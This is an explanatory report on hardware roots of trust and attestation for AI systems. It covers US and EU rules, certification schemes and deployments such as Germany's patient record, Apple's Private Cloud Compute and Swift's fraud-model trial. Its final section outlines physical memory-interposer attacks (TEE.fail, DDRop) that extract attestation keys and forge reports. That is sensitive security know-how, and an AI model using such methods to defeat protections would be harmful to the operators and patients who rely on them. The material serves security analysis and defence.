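The US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), also known as Instruction 8500.01, contains the clearest duty to buy a root of trust. New devices such as servers, desktops, laptops, tablets and phones must include a TPM where the department's configuration guides require one and the technology is available. The TPM must conform to the Trusted Computing Group's standards and arrive switched on and ready for set-up. An office that buys a device without a TPM when one was available must justify this in writing to the official who authorises the system. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still listed the instruction in November 2025.

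The configuration guides are called STIGs (Security Technical Implementation Guides). Tenable's *Windows Server 2025 domain-joined systems must have a Trusted Platform Module* reproduces one item. Servers that belong to a Windows domain, which share a central system of accounts, must have an enabled Trusted Platform Module (TPM), because without one Windows protects the keys to users' login credentials with a less secure software method.

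According to the National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), the department's instruction requires the purchase of devices with TPMs but does not require organisations to use them. The configuration guides also require organisations to protect credentials and stored data, and a TPM can help with both. Checking a machine's start-up measurements is only recommended.

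The agency gives practical reasons for not requiring more. Some uses could make devices unavailable for some missions, and few vendors publish the hashes an administrator would need as reference values. In November 2024 it knew of no finished product that combined device identity, attestation reports and reference values to decide which machines may join a network. It expects more uses to become mandatory as these gaps close.

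Many AI systems run in virtual machines, where the rules are harder to apply. NSA accepts a virtual TPM that relies on a physical one in the host, but rejects a software TPM with no link to a physical TPM or other hardware security technology. A virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine is protected by the processor, although it may not rely on a physical TPM. NSA mentions such designs but does not clearly say whether it accepts them, so a military buyer should get the authorising official's decision before signing a contract.

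### Contractors and NIST's enhanced requirements

US agencies also share *controlled unclassified information* with private companies. This is government information that needs protection but is not secret, such as some technical drawings of military equipment. NIST's Special Publication 800-172 contains extra requirements for companies that hold the most valuable information of this kind and may face well-resourced attackers.

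The 2021 edition named roots of trust in requirement 3.14.1e. A company had to verify the integrity of its critical software "using root of trust mechanisms or cryptographic signatures", so it could comply without a hardware root by checking its suppliers' signatures in software. In its advice on complying with the requirement, ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for defence companies, says that hardware roots "are considered to be more secure".

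The requirement doesn't mention hardware or continuous checks, but vendors sometimes read them into it. Continuum GRC's *Practical Implementation of NIST 800-172 Enhanced Security Requirements for CMMC Level 3* presents it in terms of hardware roots and continuous attestation. Both would be sensible for a company that expects attacks on its firmware.

In May 2026, NIST replaced the 2021 edition with Revision 3, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The final public draft, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (NIST, 2025), had changed the wording considerably. The draft's software integrity requirement calls for "integrity verification tools" and does not mention roots of trust. Its discussion section gives secure boot and TPMs as examples of root-of-trust mechanisms, alongside simpler methods such as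 checksums.

Other requirements in the draft come closer to the procedures described in this report:

| Requirement in the draft | What it asks for | How a root of trust could help |
|---|---|---|
| 03.05.03E | Identify devices by attestation, based on their configuration and known operating state | Remote attestation does this directly |
| 03.14.08E | Check the integrity of listed items at start-up, after certain events or at set intervals | Measured boot covers start-up |
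| 03.14.09E | Detect unauthorised changes by cryptographic means | Hashes and signatures, with keys in hardware |
| 03.14.10E | Protect start-up firmware | A root can reject unsigned updates |
| 03.14.15E | Run listed components only temporarily, starting from a known state | Measurements show that the restart used the approved image |

According to the discussion of device attestation, patches must also go through a managed process so that an updated device can still identify itself to others.

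Many of these requirements leave blanks for the agency or the contractor to fill in, such as which software, firmware and information the checks cover and how often they run. For AI systems, the list in the contract is more important than the general wording, because the contractor must check a model's weights for tampering only if the list includes them. If it includes only the operating system, somebody could replace the model without breaching the requirement.

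The requirements bind a company only if an agency puts them into a contract or similar agreement, and NIST does not expect agencies to select all of them. The Defense Department made its own selection for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet the security requirements in their contracts, and published the programme rule in the Federal Register (2024). Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025) explains that Level 3, the highest level, adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172. One of them is 3.14.1e. A copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, checked in February 2026, still has the 2021 wording, which allows either roots of trust or signatures.

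The timetable is uncertain. Many Level 2 contractors were to start needing certificates from outside assessors on 10 November 2026, and Level 3 requirements were due in contracts from 10 November 2027. In July 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that the department had halted the Level 2 step but kept self-assessments. *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) still described the step as suspended at the end of August. The pause affects who checks contractors' work, but they must still protect the information, as Alspach (2026) points out in *CMMC*.

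### What a hardware certificate covers

Regulators and large customers often rely on laboratories to test security hardware. In the United States, the main standard for cryptography is FIPS 140-3. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, and defence contractors have a similar duty for controlled unclassified information. NIST considers data encrypted by an unvalidated module to be unprotected.

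A *module* is the set of hardware, firmware or software that performs the cryptography within a defined boundary. The FIPS standard for modules has four levels, and software can pass at Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 requires hardware that resists and responds to attempts to open it, for example by erasing its keys. Level 4 adds stronger protection, including against unusual voltages and temperatures. "FIPS-validated" on a data sheet therefore does not prove that a product has a hardware root of trust, and a buyer should ask which level it was validated at.

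An AI service may depend on several modules, such as the processor, the software library that encrypts data for the GPU, the GPU itself and an HSM behind the key broker. A validation certificate for the HSM does not cover the other three. An agency should ask its supplier which certificate covers each module, and for which versions.

Validation applies only to the exact version that the laboratory tested, so if the manufacturer fixes a security hole, the new firmware may have no certificate for months. The agency then has to choose between validated firmware with a known hole and repaired firmware without a certificate. Certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list in September 2026. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems if they accept the risk, but should not buy them for new systems.

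Common Criteria, an international standard, covers more than cryptography. A laboratory evaluates a product against a list of security claims, and a *protection profile* provides a standard list for one type of product. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* covers the hardware and firmware that start a machine. On servers, it also covers the controller that updates the firmware. It excludes operating systems and applications, so a server certified under this profile could run any AI model, including an altered one, and its certificate would still be valid.

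### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. The article lists several kinds of attack that developers must address where appropriate, but it does not name any hardware. A root of trust helps much more against some of these attacks than against others.

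| Attack listed in Article 15 | Can a hardware root of trust help? |
|---|---|
| Manipulating the training data | Only partly. A hash can reveal changes made after someone approved the data, but not bad data in the approved set |
| Manipulating a ready-made model used in training | Again only for changes made after approval |
| Inputs designed to make the model err | No. The approved model processes the input as usual |
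| Attacks on confidentiality | Yes, against copying weights or data from memory. No, against extracting them through ordinary questions |
| Exploiting flaws in the model | No |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. According to National Law Review, credit assessment and critical infrastructure fall in the first group and medical devices in the second. A bank's model for assessing consumers' creditworthiness therefore has an earlier deadline than a hospital's diagnostic device. A model that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

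The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system with a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate for the server's TPM would cover very little of an AI system. The presumption does not extend to accuracy or robustness.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and vehicles that have their own rules. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must protect the integrity of data, programs and settings, among other things, and the act does not prescribe a root of trust for this purpose. It does, however, place security hardware itself in stricter classes:

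| Class | Examples | How the maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | Most software and devices | Own assessment |
| Important, class I | Processors and microcontrollers with security functions | Own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside assessment |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant processors and microcontrollers; hypervisors | Outside assessment or an EU certificate |
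| Critical | Devices with a tamper-protected enclosure, such as HSMs; smartcards and secure elements | As class II, until the Commission makes an EU certificate mandatory |

A TPM's class will probably depend on its form and how well it resists tampering. The act classifies a product by its core function, so containing a secure chip does not make a server a critical product. An AI accelerator with a small root of trust may likewise count as an ordinary product, since its core function is computation. Buyers therefore can't assume that an outside body has examined its root of trust.

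One duty, already in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in roots of trust. Manufacturers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users, so a hospital might learn sooner that its verifier should stop accepting a firmware version.

### Industry and vehicles

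IEC 62443-4-2 is an international standard for the components of industrial control systems, such as the controllers that run pumps or production lines. It grades components by security level, from 1 for protection against accidental or casual misuse to 4 for protection against attackers with great skill and resources. Factory owners usually make it binding by writing it into purchase contracts.

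At Level 1, embedded devices, computers and network equipment must check the integrity of their boot software. At Level 2, they must also check that it is authentic, using the product supplier's root of trust. At Level 3, components must protect certain authentication keys in hardware. The standard uses "roots of trust" to mean the keys and data that the supplier installs, not the chip that holds them, so a Level 2 component can have one without dedicated security hardware. If a factory wants an AI inspection camera with its keys in hardware, the purchase contract should specify Level 3 for the functions that use those keys.

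UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cyber risks, and must assess each type of vehicle and reduce the risks it finds. An annex links typical threats to countermeasures. For the theft or misuse of cryptographic keys, the listed countermeasure is secure storage, for example in an HSM. In a car, an HSM is usually a protected block inside a microcontroller, unlike the separate device used in a bank. A manufacturer can choose another countermeasure if it can show the approval authority that the listed one is unsuitable or insufficient. Cryptographic modules should also follow recognised standards, and the manufacturer should justify any that do not.

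### Does attestation make a system compliant?

Vendors often suggest that a system with attestation complies with HIPAA, DORA or the AI Act. The confusion comes partly from the word itself. In auditing, attestation means that a person rather than a chip vouches for something. For example, a company that has assessed itself against PCI DSS signs an "Attestation of Compliance". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* mixes the two meanings. It describes attestation as assurance about properties such as a model's performance and fairness, then lists AMD's and Intel's memory protection next to software for managing AI policies, even though no measurement by an AMD or Intel processor shows whether a model is fair.

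Signed evidence can still save an auditor a lot of work on some duties:

| Duty | What the evidence can document | What the organisation still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to patient data (HIPAA) | The key broker released keys only to approved software | The approved software limits access correctly |
| Protect data in use where necessary (DORA) | Memory encryption and the GPU's confidential mode were on | Its risk assessment justifies the choice |
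| Check software at start-up (NIST, IEC 62443-4-2) | Which firmware and software started | Its reference values were right |
| Keep devices patched (FDA, Cyber Resilience Act) | Which version was running | No serious flaw remained in that version |
| Resist tampering with the model (AI Act) | The measured program checked the weights | The approved model was sound to begin with |

Each entry in the middle column is a fact about a machine, but the rules also regulate people and purposes, and the evidence cannot show whether those requirements are met. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a hospital needs a lawful basis for processing patients' scans and must meet a further condition because they are health data. If it uses the scans to train a commercial model without such a basis, the processing is unlawful even if the server is fully attested. HIPAA similarly restricts the purposes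 for which a hospital may use or disclose patient data.

Studies on patients are needed to establish clinical validity. A matching hash shows that the hospital is running the same weights that the company tested. If the weights were different, the test results might not apply. But a model tested only on images from one make of scanner may miss tumours in images from another, even when the hash matches.

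Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A hardware root of trust can help a bank prove that it used the approved credit model for every applicant, but that proof does not show whether the model wrongly rejects more applicants from one group.

Article 14 requires human oversight, which means people must be able to understand a system's output, override it and stop the system. A measurement can show that the software with the override button was running, but not that a radiologist understood the warning, had time to look at the scan or felt free to disagree with the model.

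When evidence can document a duty, the organisation has to keep that evidence in a form that someone can check later. HIPAA requires covered organisations to keep their compliance documents for six years. A signed report from 2026 will be of little use in 2032 without the certificates, the reference values and a copy of the software that produced the hash. The hospital should store these with the key broker's records and the policy that applied on the day.

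## How do regulated organisations use it for AI?

There is little public evidence of finished AI systems in regulated sectors that depend on a hardware root of trust. Germany's national patient record processes real health data in trusted execution environments (TEEs), but the software inside manages documents rather than running an AI model. Banks have tested a shared fraud model on synthetic transactions. The public evidence for government AI is mostly vendor announcements. The best-documented AI services that rely on attestation are consumer services from Apple, Google and Meta.

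| System | Stage | What the hardware measures | Who checks it | What depends on the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's patient record | In use nationwide | Software that processes the records | The operator's HSM and attestation server | Keys to the records |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use | Software on each server | The user's device | The user's request |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use | Software on each server | The user's device checks the front-end server; Google checks the others | The user's request |
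| Meta's Private Processing | In use | Software in each confidential virtual machine | The WhatsApp app | The user's messages |
| Swift's shared fraud model | Test on synthetic data | Server that combines the banks' results | Each bank would need to | The banks' contributions to the model |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Program that runs the model, with its CPU and sometimes GPU | A key broker | Key to the model weights |
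| Check of cleared medical models | Proposal | The device's start-up software and the model file | An outside verification service | Key to the model weights |

### Germany's patient record

The *elektronische Patientenakte* (ePA) stores medical letters, laboratory results and images for people with statutory health insurance, who make up most of Germany's population. According to the news service idw, each of them was to receive a record from 15 January 2025 unless they objected. Götte (2025), in *Germany Is Rolling Out Nation-Scale Key Escrow*, writes that the nationwide rollout began in May 2025, after several delays. Practices, hospitals and pharmacies have had to use the record since October 2025, according to *Die elektronische Patientenakte wird 1 Jahr alt* (2026). BITMARCK's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026) reports that document downloads rose by 180% in twelve months.

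The record's servers process health data in plaintext, but the companies that run them must not be able to read it. Edgeless Systems' *Case study* calls this "technical operator exclusion" and says that gematik, the state-owned company that specifies the system, requires a TEE to achieve it. IBM's version of the record uses Intel processors and software from Edgeless Systems. Götte counts two approved versions, and each insurer chooses one.

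Kurtze (2025) explains on gematik's developer blog how a doctor's software connects to the TEE. The software first opens an ordinary encrypted web connection to the operator's system. Because the TEE is behind that system, the software then opens another encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The two sides agree on one secret using elliptic-curve cryptography and another using Kyber, a method meant to withstand quantum computers. They combine both secrets to derive two 256-bit keys, one for each direction, so an attacker who breaks only one method still cannot compute the keys.

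The publisher of the software signs a hash of the approved image. Fraunhofer SIT's *Abschlussbericht Sicherheitsanalyse ePA für alle* explains that an HSM stores the signed hash, so an attacker would have to get a new signed hash into the HSM to make the system accept altered software. Intel describes an attestation server that compares the hash of the running code with the developer's release. The HSM also generates the master keys. The system derives the key to each patient's record from these master keys and the patient's insurance number. Someone who stole the encrypted files would therefore also need the master keys, the insurance number and the derivation method to read them.

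Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for IT security, examined the design for gematik between May and August 2024. It judged the architecture appropriate but found 21 weaknesses, of which it rated four high, six medium and eleven low. The four high-rated ones concern people and procedures:

- At weekends and on public holidays, operators could take up to 72 hours to assess a newly reported security hole.
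- The same employee could have access to both the HSM and the backup of the master keys. By destroying both, that employee could make the records permanently unreadable.
- A single insider could shut down or damage central components.
- Suppliers did not have to follow a secure development process.

The last weakness limits what attestation can achieve. If an attacker adds malicious code before the publisher signs the image, the hash still matches, and the operator would have no way to notice, according to Fraunhofer SIT. Only two of the 21 weaknesses involved attacks on software inside the TEE, and the institute rated both low.

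In its cover letter, gematik said that it would turn some findings into new requirements, that existing rules already covered others, and that a few were outside its authority. Fraunhofer SIT had checked only the written requirements, so it recommended testing the finished systems as well.

Götte, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, is much more critical. The design assumes that nobody can break into the HSM, and it has no fallback if somebody does. An earlier version combined keys from two separate services, but the current one requires only one. The specification asks for an HSM at Level 3 of the old FIPS 140-2 standard, and Götte says a device can meet that level with a hard, opaque coating and no tamper sensors. One 256-bit secret may protect the records of tens of millions of people. Guessing such a secret is infeasible, so the greater danger is that an intelligence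 service could extract the secret from one HSM and decrypt any records the service had copied.

In the practical attacks that Götte lists, activists obtained access cards by deceiving people, found badly configured connection devices exposed on the internet, and exploited a flaw in a database used for authentication, all without breaking the TEE. Attestation offers no protection when an impostor presents a genuine card, because the approved software then correctly opens the record. Fraunhofer SIT also warned that one poorly secured medical practice could leak the records of people it had never treated. Keeping the records confidential therefore still depends heavily on contracts, card issuers and practice staff.

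Götte suggests that the record's servers process plaintext mainly to allow large-scale research on the data. If an operator later ran an AI model there, the existing hash check would not automatically cover the model's weights.

### AI services that outsiders can inspect

Götte also complains that neither the public nor researchers can meaningfully check how secure the running patient record is. Apple tried to solve this problem for Private Cloud Compute, the AI service it presented in 2024. Apple publishes the software image of every production release and enters the image's measurement in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested measurement appears in the log.

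If Apple installed a secret version of the software on a server, iPhones would not send data to that server unless Apple added the version to the log, where researchers could download and study it. Apple also provides tools for running the releases on a Mac and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. The user's device has the same role as the key broker in the earlier hospital example, and any researcher can act as the auditor.

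Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute in 2025. The auditors found a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which could under certain conditions reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at the same time. NCC Group also found three problems in the attestation software that could let an attacker disrupt the service. It concluded that the design limits access by outsiders and individual employees well, but that Google as an organisation could still access users' data. A hospital that relies on a provider's own hardware, software and verifier faces a similar risk from that provider.

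Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp users, such as message summaries, in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several ways around the attestation. In one case, the virtual machine loaded a settings file after the processor had measured the machine, so an insider at Meta could have used the file to load malicious code and the attestation report would still have looked correct. In another, the verifier accepted the firmware version a server reported without comparing it with the version in AMD's signed certificate. Meta has since fixed these flaws.

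The hospital example avoided this kind of settings-file mistake by putting the settings inside the measured image. The mistake is probably common, because engineers like to change settings without rebuilding and approving a whole image. A hospital's auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything the virtual machine reads after launch. Apart from Apple's public releases, these checks came from firms the companies had hired, and the results apply only to the versions the auditors examined.

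### A fraud model shared between banks

Banks have long used HSMs for PINs and payment keys, but the best-known attempt to use TEEs for a shared AI model is still an experiment. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, wants to train a fraud model on data from many banks, because a criminal may move money through several of them and each bank sees only its own part of the trail. The banks cannot simply pool their records, which contain confidential customer data.

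Swift's experiment uses federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving each participant's data. Google Cloud describes a central server in a TEE that sends an initial model to each bank. In federated learning, each participant then trains its copy on its own transactions and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes into a new version and starts another round.

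Even these changes can reveal something about the transactions behind them, so the server needs protection. For the TEE to help, each bank should refuse to send its changes until the server has proved that it runs the agreed program for combining them. A bank that skips this check is trusting the server's operator, as it would with an ordinary server. The TEE also does not stop a bank from contributing bad data, so the banks need rules about data quality and who is responsible when the model blocks a legitimate payment.

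Swift started with ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Standard Bank. Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing* later reported that trials with 13 banks and ten million test transactions had doubled real-time fraud detection. Broker News' *Swift and ANZ collaborate on AI fraud detection initiative* reports more narrowly that the federated model was twice as effective at finding known fraud cases as a model trained on one institution's data, and that all the transactions were synthetic.

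The improvement came from learning from more data, so it is evidence for cooperation between banks but provides little evidence about the hardware. Synthetic fraud also follows patterns that somebody programmed or copied, which may be easier for a model to learn than the methods of real criminals. Swift says it aims to demonstrate an effect on real-world fraud, but Google Cloud describes the initial scope as a "synthetic data sandbox". Microsoft quotes a Swift manager who was "exploring" a similar arrangement on Microsoft's cloud, with confidential computing protecting customers' data.

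### Government and classified clouds

Government agencies buy many computers with roots of trust, as the US military's rules on TPMs show, but they publish very little about attestation for AI. Vendors publish more. In April 2025, for example, Google and NVIDIA announced that organisations would be able to run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres, on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. The announcement shows that an agency could buy such a system, but not that any agency checks the attestation reports or withholds a key when a check fails.

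Secrecy may explain part of the gap, since an agency has good reasons not to describe a classified system. An agency may also need the technology less than a hospital does, because if it runs a model in its own guarded building with vetted staff, it already controls the people who could read its data. The model's developer has less control, because its weights are on machines it can't inspect.

### Locking model weights to approved hardware

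In the hospital example, the software company kept its weights encrypted and released the key only to an approved virtual machine. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for such arrangements, called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer". *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the intended users as companies whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, including sovereign clouds, which keep data within one country's legal borders.

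The developer signs a set of conditions for using the weights, and a key broker releases the key only to a program whose attestation meets them. The conditions can require evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU.

OPAQUE says developers can withdraw access later if the conditions change. Presumably the broker refuses the next request for the key, so a developer who wants to withdraw access quickly would have to make programs request the key often.

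OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers, hosted by Microsoft and Google. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps outsiders confirm that the published program matches its source code, but it does not test the hardware.

The public demonstration proves much less than OPAQUE's own trial. The broker and the program requesting the key both run in one ordinary process on the user's computer, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite use invented certificate roots and skip verification of the GPU's signatures. Passing them shows only that the software follows its own rules. Developers have to run another test on the machines the customer will use to find out whether real hardware enforces those rules.

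A contract still has to cover what the customer may do with the model's answers, and a hospital would still need its own auditor to examine the program that handles its scans.

### Checking that a medical model is the cleared version

When a regulator clears a diagnostic model, it relies on the manufacturer and the hospital to keep using that version. Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* proposes checking this automatically. Its example is an MRI scanner with a built-in AI model, where the central check compares the hash of the running model with the hash of the cleared version. Trzupek works for DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and would provide the verification service.

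The device maker and the AI vendor would supply the reference values, and DigiCert would act as verifier. The regulator would receive the result, and a key broker would release the decryption key for the model weights only if the check succeeded.

Many scanners have been in hospitals for years, and their makers obtained clearance for a fixed configuration that can't be freely changed. Trzupek therefore proposes adding checks around the cleared software. On a scanner with a TPM, engineers would record the start-up measurements once, while the machine is in a known-good state, and compare later measurements with them. This works only if the machine was in a good state at the time, because malware already present would become part of the reference values.

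Some older scanners have no TPM. For these, Trzupek suggests using a software TPM or deriving keys from a certificate installed at the factory. According to the slides, the certificate method proves only the state of files. A software TPM without hardware support is also limited, because malware that controls the scanner may be able to control the TPM too. A regulator should probably treat a report from either method as a useful inventory record, not as strong proof.

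Even a real TPM would not give the scanner all the protections the slides describe. According to the slides, the AI vendor's weights are decrypted only inside encrypted memory, and the vendor cannot see the hospital's scans. A TPM does not encrypt the computer's main memory, so both protections need a processor with a TEE, which an old scanner is unlikely to have.

Blocking a program that fails the check is usually safe in an office, but a scanner that stops with a patient inside could be dangerous. Trzupek proposes enforcing the check only when the machine starts or requests a key, repeating it between procedures, and defining a safe reduced mode in advance. The device maker and the hospital would have to agree on what that mode allows. For example, the scanner might continue to take images while the AI model stays off and a radiologist reads them unaided.

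The slides present a log as evidence that the system works. It records DigiCert's service checking a machine, releasing a model's key and writing a receipt to a public log. The machine is a newly created confidential virtual machine, which Trzupek calls the easy case elsewhere in the slides. The log in the slides does not show an MRI scanner passing the check.

Regulators would also need to record a hash for every cleared model. Trzupek acknowledges that the industry has no standard format for reference values for model weights, although it has one for firmware. The list of hashes would need regular updates, because US law lets manufacturers get advance authorisation for certain changes to a device.

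### Certificates for the tests behind an approval

A matching hash shows that a hospital uses the model the regulator cleared, but the regulator must also be able to trust the test results behind the clearance. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison), a former US health regulator argues that the current process depends too much on "social trust". Companies submit test reports as PDFs, sometimes with screenshots, and officials find it very hard to verify what the companies did. Morrison expects verification to get harder as companies use AI in their own work and develop products with data from many hospitals.

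Morrison, who left government after 17 years to join the technology company EQTY Lab, proposes using the hardware root of trust to certify each step of the process. While a program runs in a TEE, EQTY Lab's software records hashes of the data and code, where the program ran and who ran it. It links these records so that an auditor can follow a model from its training data to its test scores without seeing the data or repeating the work.

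EQTY Lab demonstrated this with MindEye2, a research model that uses scans of brain activity to reconstruct what a person saw. The record identified the training data and showed that the computations had run on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. Morrison puts the added cost at 10% of the computing cost. However, MindEye2 is not a medical product under review, and the demonstration did not involve a regulator accepting a certificate in place of a report.

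A certificate like this would make it harder to invent a test result or secretly swap the model between the test and the sale. A company could still run 20 tests and submit only the best result, so a regulator would need to require companies to register tests in advance or disclose all of them.

Related tools are at an early stage. RAND lists AICert, Mithril Security's tool for tracing how a model was trained, but warned in August 2025 that it was still under development and should not be used in production. A regulator could start by asking only for a signed report on the final test, with hashes of the model and the test data. It could then compare the model hash in that report with the hash of the model on the scanners the manufacturer sells.

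## Can someone with physical access defeat it?

Yes. Since October 2025, researchers have broken the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server processors with devices that cost less than $1,000. On Intel machines, they could also forge the attestation reports that a key broker relies on. The attacker needs brief access to the server and control of its software, and a dishonest operator already has both. Intel and AMD say their products don't protect against such attacks. Anyone who relies on attestation therefore needs to know where the server is and who has physical access to it.

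### What server processors gave up to encrypt more memory

A server's main memory is on separate modules plugged into the board. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to these modules and decrypts it when it returns. The attacks in this section use an interposer between a module and its slot to watch or disturb the encrypted traffic. They succeed without breaking the encryption algorithm because the processors' memory encryption lacks randomisation and freshness.

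Encryption is *randomised* if storing the same value twice produces two different results, and *deterministic* if it produces the same result each time. Suppose an AI program writes each patient's result, either "clear" or "suspicious", to the same place in memory:

| Patient | Result | Stored with deterministic encryption | Stored with randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clear | K7 | K7 |
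| Second | Clear | K7 | M4 |
| Third | Suspicious | P2 | X9 |
| Fourth | Clear | K7 | B1 |

An observer without the key cannot decrypt K7. But with deterministic encryption, the observer can see that the third result differs from the others, and anyone who knows the first patient's result can work out all four. The observer can learn nothing from the randomised column.

*Freshness* is the guarantee that a value read from memory is the last one written there. Suppose the third write never reaches the memory module. The module still holds the second patient's ciphertext, K7, which decrypts correctly, so the program reports the third patient as clear. Randomised encryption would not prevent this, because the ciphertext M4 would decrypt correctly too. The processor would need a record of how recent the value should be, such as a version number for each block of memory.

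Intel's and AMD's server processors lack both properties. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that their encryption combines the data with the physical memory address. The same data therefore produce different ciphertext at different addresses, but identical ciphertext every time the processor writes them to the same address under the same key. According to *YAVIN* (2026), a research design for a new kind of memory, the widely used AES-XTS method keeps data confidential but provides neither integrity nor freshness.

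Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older trusted execution environment, protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. The PC version encrypted the same data differently each time it was written to memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

Larger memories need more version numbers. If every 64-byte block had an 8-byte version number, a terabyte of memory would need about 128 gigabytes of them. The processor could not hold that many, so it would have to store them in the exposed memory, protect them there and look them up whenever it used the data.

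### TEE.fail: reading a key from encrypted memory

The first inexpensive attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. WireTap, disclosed in September 2025, extracted an SGX attestation key by monitoring memory traffic with equipment that cost about $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Battering RAM followed within days and needed less than $50 of equipment (The Hacker News, 2025). It made different memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which let an attacker read and change protected data. The researchers told SecurityWeek (2025) that a more advanced device might do the same on DDR5, the memory in newer servers.

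TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, extended WireTap to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of watching a server's memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's own publication, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected too.

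On an Intel server, attestation depends on a private key that Intel certifies for that particular processor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small program signed by Intel derives this key from secrets in the hardware and signs with it. Those secrets stay in the chip, but the program's working data pass through main memory.

While signing, the program looks up entries in a table, and the entries it needs depend on secret numbers. Because the encryption is deterministic, an observer can recognise each entry by its encrypted form, work out the secret numbers and calculate the private key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation and did not have to open the chip.

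The researchers attacked a fully updated machine that had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. It adds that Intel's verification procedure gave the highest status even to a report the researchers had forged with nonsensical measurements.

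An attacker with the stolen key can use any computer to sign a report with any content. In the hospital example, the forged report would contain a hash of the attacker's public key and still pass all the verifier's checks. The hospital's broker would then use that public key to encrypt the decryption key for the scans, so the attacker could read it.

The researchers also used the stolen Intel key to defeat NVIDIA's attestation, without breaking into an NVIDIA chip. They presented a GPU report from another computer as their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection.

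The usual safeguards against such a swap depend on a genuine CPU report. An attacker who forges the report can falsely state in it that measured software checked the attached GPU. The attacker can also include the other computer's GPU report, so Manifold Labs' design does not help either.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a customer's signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. A feature of these processors hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the traffic on the wires to memory. They do not report stealing AMD's attestation key. Intel's designs are more exposed to that theft because, according to Sakurai, they hold the attestation key in main memory.

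Moving the attestation key somewhere safer would therefore solve only part of the problem. The researchers showed this on Intel as well by taking the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain system, from a protected program without using the stolen attestation key. An attacker could presumably look for a hospital's scan key in the same way.

### DDRop: making the processor sign a false report

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, describes an attack that exploits the lack of freshness. A device makes selected memory writes disappear, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The parts cost $159, not counting development or assembly. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest remotely. Earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier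 to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

In Intel's TDX, trusted firmware manages encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can use. The firmware clears each table before using it. If the writes that clear it are lost, the table keeps old entries that the attacker prepared, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any memory in the server.

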